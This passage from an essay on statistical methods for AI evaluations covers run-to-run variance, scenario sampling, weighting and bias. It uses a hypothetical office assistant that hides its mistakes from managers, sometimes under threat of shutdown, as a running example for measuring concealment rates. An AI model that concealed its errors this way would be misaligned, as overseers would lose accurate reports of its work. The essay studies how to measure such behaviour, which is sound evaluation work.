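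The ICC varies widely in practice. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search. The ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models.

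They recommend reporting the ICC as a measure of an agent's consistency, and they label values below 0.5 "poor" and values of 0.75 or more "good". Those labels can mislead, because the ICC also depends on how much the questions differ. GPT-5 with search was the most accurate model on FRAMES but had the lowest ICC, mainly because its success rate varied less from question to question. Its between-question variance was about half that of GPT-4o with search. A low ICC even helps a team estimating an average rate, because it makes repeats more informative.

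Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates of the ICC itself settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on more structured tasks but took 32 or more on complex ones. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Much of this drift seems to come from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed question averages as the between-question variance. With few repeats, those averages contain run-to-run noise, so the formula overestimates τ² by about σ²/N. If the true ICC were 0.30, this error alone would produce estimates of about 0.48 with two runs and 0.36 with eight.

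Subtracting an estimate of σ²/N from the variance of the observed rates removes most of the problem. A team can run a pilot of, say, 30 scenarios with five runs each. To estimate σ², it calculates p̂(1 − p̂) × N/(N − 1) for each scenario, where p̂ is the observed rate and N is the number of runs, and averages the results. The variance of the 30 observed rates, minus σ²/N, then estimates τ². This estimate will still be rough, but adding scenarios would improve it more reliably than running 32 repeats of each.

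A more serious problem is their paper's formula for the standard error of an agent's accuracy over n questions and T trials, √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/(Tn)), where μ̂ is the observed accuracy. The formula ignores clustering, the similarity between runs of the same question. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA level, with 53 questions and 22.7% accuracy, it would give a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. The interval they report is ±8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the question averages. Readers are better off following the method used for the reported results than the formula.

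### When a new scenario costs more than a run

If every run costs the same and scenarios are free, the best plan is to run as many scenarios as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 400 runs, where running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. They assume that the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance, which implies an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. But the advice doesn't depend on that assumption. With an ICC of 0.3, the reduction would still be 61%.

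Scenarios are rarely free, though. Someone has to write the emails, build the spreadsheets and check that the simulated manager behaves sensibly. Milletarì and Kundu leave the question of budgets to future work, but the answer follows from their variance formula. Let a new scenario cost c_s and a run cost c_r. With a budget B, the team can afford M = B/(c_s + N × c_r) scenarios, so the variance is

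Var = (τ² + σ²/N)(c_s + N × c_r)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on N. One is τ² × N × c_r, which grows with N, and the other is σ² × c_s/N, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and this happens at

N = √((c_s/c_r) × (σ²/τ²))

Suppose a scenario costs $50 to write and a run costs $2. With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.16, the best number of repeats is √(25 × 4) = 10. A budget of $7,000 would then buy:

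| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 116 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 77 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 28 | 3.9 points |

Anything from 5 to 20 repeats works almost equally well, so the team needs only a rough idea of the costs and variances. The best number of repeats grows with the square root of the cost of a scenario relative to a run, so a scenario would have to cost 2,500 times as much as a run before 100 repeats were best.

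A team may have good reason to run more repeats than the formula suggests. It may have already used all its scenarios, or it may want to know which ones cause trouble. With ten runs of a scenario, the 95% interval for that scenario alone can be more than 50 percentage points wide.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agents' results vary from run to run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. They combined three models, two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings into 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 problems, which produced 60,000 records of agents at work.

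Developers usually publish the score from a single run of each problem. Each configuration had ten scores, and the highest and lowest were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. In one case, at temperature 0, two runs of the same problem were identical for 93 tokens before they diverged, and only one fixed the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical run-to-run variation, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to improvements on the same 500 problems, because the calculation does not include τ².

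Repeats help much less when the goal is to estimate performance on software problems in general. With one of the scaffolds, the model DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the 500 problems on average, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Setting σ²/500 = 0.015² gives a within-problem variance σ² of about 0.11. This is about half of the total variance, 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so the ICC is roughly 0.5. Ten runs reduce the standard error on these 500 problems from 1.5 to about 0.5 points. If the 500 are a random sample of software problems, ten runs reduce the standard error for the whole population only from 2.1 to 1.6 points.

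*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, with varied instructions, time limits, models and other settings. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same configuration. This is strong evidence about how noisy agents are on those tasks, but a claim about scientific work in general would rest on only four tasks (M = 4).

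#### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average can hide the difference between an agent that solves half of its tasks every time and one that solves every task half of the time. Researchers use two measures to tell them apart. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success rate ρ,

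pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ and pass^k = ρᵏ

Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average over tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues report the following figures for two of their agents.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because DeepSWE solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Because of this between-scenario variance, an evaluator can't work out pass@5 from the average score.

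The same calculation applies to unwanted behaviour. Two assistants might each hide 30% of their mistakes on average, but one has a 30% chance of hiding the mistake in every scenario, while the other always hides it in 30% of scenarios and never in the rest. If the same scenario comes up five times, the first assistant has an 83% chance of hiding the mistake at least once, and the second has a 30% chance.

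If an agent succeeds in c of N runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(N, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k). Milletarì and Kundu warn against raising the observed rate c/N to the power k, which overestimates pass^k on average. With a true success rate of 50%, pass^5 is 3.1%, but this method applied to ten runs gives 6.7% on average.

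They also compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose, but its pass@5 did not change significantly and its pass@20 stayed almost the same. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do.

### Clustered and paired standard errors

Scenarios often come in families, as when a team writes 50 situations and produces six variants of each. The 300 variants provide less information than 300 independent scenarios would, because an assistant that hides a mistake from one client will probably hide it from another.

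Social scientists handle such data with *clustered standard errors*, which Miller brought to the evaluation of language models. The calculation starts with the ordinary standard error for n results and adds a correction for similarity within each cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average of all the results, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different results i and j in the same cluster. If results in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.44. The correction increased the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

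The clusters should be the largest units that the team can treat as independent, so all runs of all variants of a situation belong in one cluster. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, follows this rule in studying whether further training makes models more self-interested or less willing to accept human control. The test for each tendency has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. Kaplan treats the 30 questions, rather than the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units and estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this kind of resampling.

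Comparisons between two models offer a chance to remove some of the variance. If both models face the same scenarios, the team can subtract one model's rate from the other's in each scenario and calculate the standard error of those differences. A scenario that makes concealment tempting for both models then has little effect on the result. With independent runs for each model, the variance of the average difference is

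Var = (ω² + σ²_A/N + σ²_B/N)/M

where ω² is the variance of the true difference between the models across scenarios. If both models have the same τ² and their rates have a correlation r, then ω² = 2τ²(1 − r). When r is 0.5, pairing halves the between-scenario part of the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

Suppose two assistants have the variances used above and r is 0.8, so ω² = 0.016. With 100 scenarios and ten runs per model, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points without pairing and 2.2 with it. With pairing, detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% power takes 2.80² × (0.016 + 0.032)/0.05², or about 151 scenarios. Pairing helped more in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison. On banking tasks, the standard errors of the model's scores were 3.0 points before training and 3.4 after. If the two scores had come from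 separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been 4.5 points, but they report 1.2 for the paired difference.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from the model's answers. Asking the same questions again with new seeds measures only the prediction noise. Pairing two models' results by question removes much of the data noise when the same questions are hard for both models, and repeats reduce the prediction noise that remains. Wang finds that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

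Repeats therefore help more in a paired comparison than in an estimate of a single rate. In the example, going from 10 to 100 runs of each scenario reduces the unpaired standard error only from 3.3 to 2.9 points, but the paired one from 2.2 to 1.4. At $50 per scenario and $2 per run, the best number of repeats rises from 10 for a single rate to about 16 per model for a paired comparison.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise from the answers instead of running more repeats. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 100%. This eliminates the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeats cannot reduce.

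### Fixed scenarios or a random sample

These calculations include τ² only if the team wants to generalise from the scenarios it tested to a larger population, in which case the scenarios are *random*. If the team cares only about the scenarios it tested, they are *fixed*, and the variance is just σ²/(MN). With ten scenarios, 100 runs of each and an average concealment rate of 28%, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 percentage points if the scenarios are fixed and ±15 if they are random.

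Psychologists have argued about this choice for decades. Suppose volunteers recognise the nouns on one list faster than the verbs on another. The usual test treated the volunteers as a sample of people but the words as fixed, so a significant result could have come from a few unusually easy nouns. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) argued that researchers drawing conclusions about nouns and verbs in general must treat the words as a sample too. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) extended the argument to photographs, stories and other materials, and proposed statistical models that allow for chance in the choice of both people and materials.

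The size of the possible error supports Clark's side. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which there was no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among only the people or only the words gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. But tests that allowed for both kinds of variation were very conservative, and would miss real effects, when the words hardly differed or everyone responded to the treatment in much the same way.

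Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to how psychologists had applied Clark's advice. According to Schuurman's (2011) lecture slides, they argued that Clark's correction assumes researchers pick words randomly and independently, but researchers often match the two word lists for length and frequency, or use every word in both conditions. In their view, either design prevents a list of easy words from creating a false difference, so the simpler test is enough.

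AI researchers can nearly always run the same scenarios in both conditions, which guards against bias in the comparison. But this doesn't show whether the result will hold in new scenarios, because a change can have different effects in different scenarios. Of the 104 banking tasks in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the trained model did better on 69 and worse on 28. Pairing doesn't remove this variation, which ω² measures, so a team that wants to predict the effect on other banking tasks has to include it.

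Treating scenarios as fixed is still reasonable when no others matter, as when a developer wants to know whether an update has cured 40 known failures. Hand-picked scenarios are also not a random sample, so treating them as one relies on a false assumption. But treating them as random fits the way people use results. Few readers care about ten particular simulated offices, and a headline such as "AI assistant hides 28% of its mistakes" describes many more than those ten.

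The NIST report by Keller and colleagues deals with the dispute by asking evaluators to say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed, or generalized accuracy, which treats them as random. For generalized accuracy, the report compares simple averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a basic version, each scenario has a rate ρᵢ given by

ln(ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ)) = β + uᵢ

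where β sets the general level and the model treats each uᵢ as a random draw from a normal distribution. The software estimates β and the spread of the uᵢ from all the runs together. Keller and colleagues value this approach partly because it also estimates the difficulty of each question and splits the variance into its parts. Its weakness is the assumed bell curve, which fits badly if, for example, the assistant always confesses in most scenarios and always lies in a few.

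The office team could sensibly report both intervals: 28% ± 2.5 points for these ten scenarios and 28% ± 15 points for scenarios like them. If the team wrote the ten scenarios itself, even the wider interval accounts only for chance in the selection, not for any tendency to write scenarios where concealment is unusually tempting.

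## How scenarios are chosen, and the bias that repetition leaves

Most teams write their scenarios, have a language model write them, or collect cases that have caused trouble before. Few draw them at random. Each method gives results about a different population of scenarios, which may not be the one the team wants to know about.

### The target population and the sampling frame

To draw scenarios at random, a team needs what survey statisticians call a *sampling frame*, a list or other source that contains every case the sample could include. For a telephone survey, the frame is a list of phone numbers. For the office assistant, it might be last month's logs of what users asked for and what the assistant did.

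A sampling frame rarely matches the target population exactly. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the assistant will hide mistakes from customers next year. The logs cover only last month and leave out customers who refuse to share their data. They also contain the current version's mistakes, and next year's version will make different ones. A random sample from the logs represents the logs, but the developer can't use a statistical formula to calculate how well it represents next year's customers.

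The team also has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose one large firm sends the assistant 500 tasks a month and 100 small firms send five each. The assistant hides a mistake in 2% of the large firm's tasks and 10% of the small firms' tasks. A team that draws tasks at random will get about 6%. A team that draws a firm at random, and then one of its tasks, will get about 9.9%. Both figures are correct, but the first is the rate across all tasks and the second is the average of the firms' rates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system their findings cover, and treat a single study as evidence about one configuration.

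### Ways of choosing scenarios

Researchers who write scenarios by hand can control every detail and include situations that nobody has recorded yet. Their results cover only the situations they thought of and found worth testing. Researchers looking for concealment, for example, tend to write about an embarrassing mistake and a demanding manager, because a scenario without temptation seems like a waste of effort. Writing more scenarios reduces the effect of chance variation between them, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from the researchers' habits.

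Some teams instead list the details that might matter and combine them. With five details that have two settings each, such as a calm or an angry manager, *full crossing* produces 2⁵ = 32 scenarios. *Partial crossing* uses a subset, such as the 16 scenarios in which the five settings, each coded as +1 or −1, multiply to +1. Every pair of settings still occurs together in four scenarios, and the team can estimate the effect of each detail and of each pair if interactions among three or more details are negligible. Crossing is a good way to find out which details matter, but the average over all the scenarios describes an artificial world in which every combination is equally common.

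A language model can write hundreds of scenarios in an hour, but the average result across them reflects the mix of scenarios that this model produces from this prompt. If a team asks for 500 office mistakes and 200 of them are wrong email attachments, wrong attachments get a weight of 40% in the average, whatever their share in real offices. Many of the 500 will also resemble one another, so the team should group similar scenarios into clusters when it calculates the standard error.

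Building scenarios from documented uses ties them more closely to real work. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University did this for financial services. Experts in the sector filled in a worksheet for each use of AI, covering its users, intended outcomes, possible harms and measures of success. The uses included drafting credit memos, supporting an internal call centre and filing reports of suspicious activity. A language model then expanded six such uses into 107 detailed scenarios in three stages, and people reviewed the output of each stage.

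These 107 scenarios describe versions of six uses that the experts named, which Choong and colleagues call illustrative and not exhaustive. A team that averaged a model's results over all the scenarios would weight each use by how many scenarios it happened to have. For conclusions about financial services in general, the number of independent units is closer to six than to 107.

Random draws from usage logs come closest to a statistical sample. Williams and colleagues, for example, uniformly sampled conversation turns at OpenAI. The results describe the logged traffic of the period sampled, minus whatever the researchers filtered out. They also depend on how faithfully the researchers can recreate a logged situation for a new model.

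Random draws will contain few examples of an uncommon kind of use. If correcting accounts makes up 5% of the assistant's work, there is a 36% chance that 20 random tasks include none of it. In a *stratified* draw, the team divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each, which guarantees some cases from every group. The unadjusted result describes the mix the team chose, but if the team knows each group's real share, it can weight the groups' results by those shares to estimate the rate for the whole frame.

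The last method is to pick cases because they provoke failure, and the result then describes failures that someone has already found. This also exaggerates how persistent the failures are. Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios once each, and the assistant has a 5% chance of hiding the mistake in each. About 50 runs will end in concealment. If the team runs those 50 scenarios again, it should expect only two or three concealments, because the assistant was no more likely to hide the mistake in them than in the others. When estimating a scenario's failure rate, a team should therefore never count the runs it used to select that scenario.

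Choosing scenarios from a model's past failures also biases comparisons between versions. If a developer collects 200 cases in which the current version hid a mistake and then tests the next version on them, it will probably see an improvement even if the next version is no better overall. The set contains none of the cases that the current version handled honestly, and the next version's failures may be among those.

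### Weighting

Suppose the assistant does three kinds of work, and the team has measured how often a task of each kind ends with the assistant hiding a mistake.

| Kind of work | Share of traffic | Rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Sending files | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Correcting accounts | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |

The overall rate is the sum of the last column, 0.73%. The plain average of the three rates is 3.7%, about five times the overall rate, because it counts correcting accounts as a third of the assistant's work.

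More than two thirds of the weighted rate comes from 5% of the traffic, so the estimate is sensitive to that share. If correcting accounts really made up 10% of the traffic and questions about documents 75%, the overall rate would be 1.2%. Weighting couldn't correct for a test set with no accounting tasks, because the team could only average the other two kinds and would report 0.24%.

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss. If case i has weight wᵢ, the effective sample size is

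n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. Suppose the team draws 1,000 tasks of each of the three kinds and runs each task once. Questions about documents are 80% of the traffic but a third of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.80/0.333 = 2.4. Tasks of the other two kinds have weights of 0.45 and 0.15. Kish's formula gives 3,000²/[1,000 × (2.4² + 0.45² + 0.15²)], or about 1,500, so weighting appears to halve the effective sample size.

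The same formula can be written as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derives a matching factor for samples that cover only a small part of the population.

Kish's formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every group. That is badly wrong here, because concealment hardly ever occurs in questions about documents, and the outcomes there vary very little. The actual variance of a stratified estimate is the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the groups, where W is a group's share of traffic, p its rate and n the number of tasks drawn from it. Three ways to spread 3,000 tasks give quite different standard errors:

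| Method | Questions | Files | Accounts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all traffic | about 2,400 | about 450 | about 150 | 0.155 points |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.104 points |
| Best split | 1,374 | 811 | 815 | 0.101 points |

The 1,500 draws in the equal split give about the same precision as 6,700 random draws. The best split makes each group's sample size proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), which favours groups that are large or variable. A team won't know the rates in advance, but a rough guess from a pilot is enough, since equal numbers do almost as well. Importance sampling, a method for very rare events, also oversamples the cases most likely to show a behaviour and corrects with weights.

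Weighting corrects the mix of groups, but it doesn't help if the scenarios within a group are unlike the real cases. For example, every accounting task in the test set might involve much more money than most real ones do.

### Bias and variance together

A common measure of accuracy that includes both bias and chance is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. Let p be the real rate, p̂ the team's estimate, and m the average that p̂ would have over many repetitions of the whole study. The error p̂ − p is the sum of a chance part, p̂ − m, and a fixed part, m − p. Squaring that sum gives

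(p̂ − p)² = (p̂ − m)² + 2(p̂ − m)(m − p) + (m − p)²

Over many repetitions the first term averages to the variance. The middle term averages to zero, because p̂ − m does. The last term never changes and is the square of the bias. So

MSE = variance + bias²

Suppose the assistant hides 10% of its mistakes in real use but 15% in scenarios of the kind the team writes. The bias is 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. An estimate from n real mistakes drawn at random would have no bias and a variance of 0.10 × 0.90/n, which equals 0.0025 when n is 36. So even with endless runs, the team's estimate can't be more accurate than one from 36 real mistakes drawn at random.

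The next table shows how the team approaches that limit if every run uses a new scenario of the same kind. The typical error is the square root of the MSE, and the last column gives the chance that a 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate of 10%.

| Runs | Typical error | Equivalent representative draws | Chance that the interval contains 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 points | 6 | 82% |
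| 100 | 6.1 points | 24 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 34 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 points | 36 | practically zero |

More runs improve the estimate, but hardly at all after the first thousand. The interval becomes more misleading, because it narrows around 15%, which is not the true value. A team with 36 representative draws would report an interval about 20 points wide, which fairly reflects its uncertainty, while a team with 10,000 runs would report one less than 2 points wide that excludes the true value.

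In general, a bias of b limits a study to the accuracy of p(1 − p)/b² representative draws. At a real rate of 10%, a bias of 1 point allows 900 and a bias of 10 points only 9. With M scenarios and N runs of each, the full formula is

MSE = b² + τ²/M + σ²/(MN)

Neither more repeats nor more scenarios of the same kind affect b². To reduce it, the team has to change how it chooses or writes the scenarios, or correct the result with information from outside the study.

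### Meng's result for very large samples

Meng starts from a population of N cases, of which n end up in the data. Each case has a value G, such as 1 if the assistant hid the mistake and 0 if it didn't, and an indicator R that is 1 if the case is in the data and 0 otherwise. Let f = n/N be the fraction included, σ the standard deviation of G in the population, and ρ the correlation between R and G across all N cases. Then

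sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This identity is exact and holds for any data set, however it was collected, as long as the recorded values are right. The three factors measure the quality of the selection, the quantity of data and the difficulty of the problem. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*, which is positive if cases with high values of G are more likely to be included.

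Even a tiny correlation can cause a large bias. Suppose the assistant makes a million mistakes a year and hides 10% of them, and the team examines 1,000 of them, of which it hid 15%. Here σ is 0.3 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 31.6, so ρ is 0.05/(0.3 × 31.6), or about 0.005. This correlation produces the same 5-point bias and the same limit of 36 draws, though most researchers would dismiss it as negligible.

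Under simple random sampling, ρ isn't exactly zero in any one sample, but its typical size is 1/√(N − 1). It shrinks as the population grows, which is why a random sample of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. Other ways of selecting cases offer no such guarantee. Dividing the actual error by the standard error for a random sample of the same size gives

ρ√(N − 1)

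so if ρ stays the same, the error in these units grows with the square root of the population. Meng calls this the *law of large populations*. In the office example the error is about 5 standard errors. With the same ρ and f in a population 100 times larger, the team would examine 100,000 cases and still be off by 5 points, but that would now be 53 standard errors.

Meng illustrates this with the 2016 US presidential election. From a large online survey, he estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, polls that together reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. The usual formula would give such polls a margin of error of 0.06 points, when the real margin would be about 5 points. In a tied race, response rates of 0.95% among Trump's supporters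 and 1.05% among everyone else would be enough to produce this correlation.

*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about Meng's paradox, quotes a comment that attributes the problem to error bars that show only sampling error when they should show total error. The office team could roughly follow this advice. If it gets 15% from 1,000 runs and thinks its choice of scenarios might have shifted the result by up to 5 points in either direction, it can widen its interval from about 13–17% to about 8–22%. The 5 points are a judgement, but leaving them out means assuming the scenarios add no bias.

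The sample alone can't give a better estimate of ρ, because every case in it was included (R = 1) and it therefore contains no direct information about how included cases differ from the rest. Meng could estimate ρ only because the election later showed the true result. An AI developer may be able to do something similar by comparing a forecast with behaviour after release.

Size does help when the data cover most of the population. Meng compares a data set covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% of it that has a 60% response rate. The large set is more accurate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. A developer whose customers nearly all share their logs can therefore tolerate some self-selection. Teams that write a few hundred scenarios cover a negligible fraction of real situations, so they don't get this benefit.

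Meng's formula describes a selection from real cases, so it doesn't cover invented scenarios. Even if the team picks real mistakes at random, the assistant may act differently in the simulated copies because of their wording or lack of realism, and that error is in addition to the selection error that ρ measures.

Non-random samples can still be useful, depending on how well researchers understand and correct for the selection. The standard cautionary tale about them is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election, which wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would win. Only 24% of the people who received a ballot returned it, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so. Matthew Salganik, who tells the story in his textbook *Bit by Bit*, thinks many people wrongly conclude from it that researchers can learn nothing from a non-random sample.

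### What "representative" can mean

A team that calls its scenarios representative may mean any of several things. In four articles published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how the term "representative sample" is used. *Statistics and language* recounts that they identified nine common meanings. Sometimes the term is only unsupported praise for the data. It can also mean that nothing influenced which cases were selected, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that it consists of typical cases, or that it covers every important kind of case. It can also refer to a particular sampling method, or mean that the sample is good enough for its purpose.

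These meanings conflict in practice. A set with 1,000 tasks from each of the assistant's three kinds of work covers all three, but it is not a miniature of that work, and its plain average was five times too high. A single ordinary office with an ordinary manager is typical but covers almost nothing. Random draws are free of selection, but a sample of 20 may well miss the accounting tasks that matter most.

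Statisticians disagree about whether a sample's representativeness depends on how it was drawn or on what it contains. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends the older idea of purposive sampling, in which a sample is representative if it is balanced on all relevant features, even if it wasn't drawn at random. This suits small sets of scenarios, where a random draw can easily be lopsided. But a team can only balance the features it knows about, and nobody has a complete list of what makes a language model hide a mistake. Random selection also balances the unknown features, though only on average. A stratified draw combines the two methods by balancing a few known features and leaving the rest to chance.

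The psychologist Egon Brunswik made a related argument in the 1940s and 1950s. He observed that experimenters took care to sample people but invented the situations they put them in. He proposed *representative design* instead. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes this as either randomly sampling stimuli from the environment or creating stimuli that preserve its properties. In a passage reproduced by the Brunswik Society (2022), he argued that researchers who sample situations from a well-defined "ecology" can use ordinary sampling statistics to generalise to all of it.

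Brunswik's 1944 study had one participant and many situations, the reverse of the usual experiment. He had a graduate student interrupted at intervals as she went about her day, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home. Each time, she had to indicate what was most conspicuous to her. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote his assessment that the situations might not be perfectly representative of life but were more so than any laboratory design could hope to be.

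Brunswik's objection applies directly to crossed scenarios, because in real life details occur together. Suppose the assistant's concealment rate depends on the size of the error and the manager's mood as follows:

| Error and manager | Concealment rate | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Small error, calm manager | 10% | 75% |
| Small error, angry manager | 20% | 5% |
| Costly error, calm manager | 30% | 5% |
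| Costly error, angry manager | 80% | 15% |

The real rate is 22%, but full crossing with equal weights gives 35%. A more careful team might find that 20% of errors are costly and 20% of managers are angry, and weight its results to match. If it assumes that the two are unrelated, it will expect them to occur together in only 4% of cases and will estimate a rate of 17.6%. Both percentages are right, but the estimate is too low because costly errors make managers angry, so the two coincide more often than that.

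Experimental psychologists objected that Brunswik's programme was difficult or impossible to carry out, asking how anyone could sample situations. The Brunswik Society notes that the objection was still being made in 1998. It is weaker for an AI product already in use, because evaluators can sample situations from its logs. It remains a good objection for a product that doesn't exist yet or an emergency that has never happened.

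### When an unrepresentative test is enough

The psychologist Douglas Mook gave the best-known defence of artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argued that many experimenters never meant their laboratory results to generalise to real life, though critics often fault such results for failing to. An experiment may instead show that something can occur, even if it rarely does, or test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory. When researchers do generalise, artificial conditions can strengthen the case, as when an effect appears in a setting that ought to suppress it.

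Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, explains the argument about theories with an everyday example. Someone sees a wet freeway and concludes that it has rained, but another person suggests that somebody washed the road. To decide between the two explanations, they could look at streets in a nearby town, which resemble the freeway, or at leaves on top of a ten-metre tree, which don't. The leaves are better evidence because washing could also explain wet streets but is unlikely to explain wet leaves at that height. Evidence that closely imitates the original event may fit both theories and so fail to separate them.

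The same reasoning applies to the office assistant. Suppose someone claims that it hides mistakes only when a manager might punish it. The team could write a scenario with no manager, in which the assistant fills in an automatic form about whether the mailing went correctly, with a note that the answer has no consequences. If the assistant regularly lies on the form, the claim is false, even though no real office works like this.

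Chow also argues that a new situation is a reason to doubt a theory only if the theory suggests that the difference matters. That is reasonable for a theory that specifies the relevant features. Explanations of why language models hide mistakes are seldom that precise, so the argument gives less support for extending a result from one simulated office to another.

Mook's point about what *can* occur also needs some care with language models. At any temperature above 0, every token has some chance of being chosen, so a model can in principle write almost anything unless the software excludes unlikely tokens. An existence claim therefore has to include a rate to be informative. "The assistant hides its mistake in 30% of runs when the manager threatens to shut it down" is much more informative than "the assistant can hide a mistake", and repeated runs are the right way to establish that rate.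 Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a grader that wrongly flags one honest run in 1,000 will report about ten concealments in 10,000 honest runs.

Risk managers make a similar distinction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate risk identification, which asks what could happen, from risk analysis, which asks what can be measured about its likelihood and impact. An unrepresentative test can contribute a great deal to identification. For the scenario with the threatening manager, the line falls roughly here:

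| Claim | Can the unrepresentative test support it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant sometimes hides a mistake under threat | Yes, with checked transcripts |
| It does so in about 30% of runs of this scenario | Yes, with enough runs |
| A threat raises the rate in this scenario | Yes, if the team also runs it without the threat |
| The assistant hides about 30% of its mistakes at work | No |
| It hides more mistakes at work than a rival model | No |
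| An instruction that halves the rate here will halve it at work | No |

Mook's argument doesn't support a reassuring result either. If the assistant confesses in every run of an artificial scenario, the team has learned that concealment is uncommon in that scenario, but it may be common in offices that differ from it. No number of successes in an unrepresentative set of scenarios can establish that the assistant never hides mistakes, although one failure would disprove it.

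Defenders of laboratory research often appeal to Mook, which Mitchell (2012) lists among the standard replies to doubts about external validity. Another is to check whether the result holds in the field. A claim about frequency needs at least some field evidence, even if it is only an estimate of how often the tested situation arises. If one task in 10,000 involves a manager who threatens the assistant after a mistake, and the assistant behaves as it did in the simulation, then it hides at least 3 mistakes in every 100,000 tasks. At ten million tasks a year, that is at least 300 hidden mistakes. The total could be far higher because the calculation excludes tasks in which the manager makes no threats.

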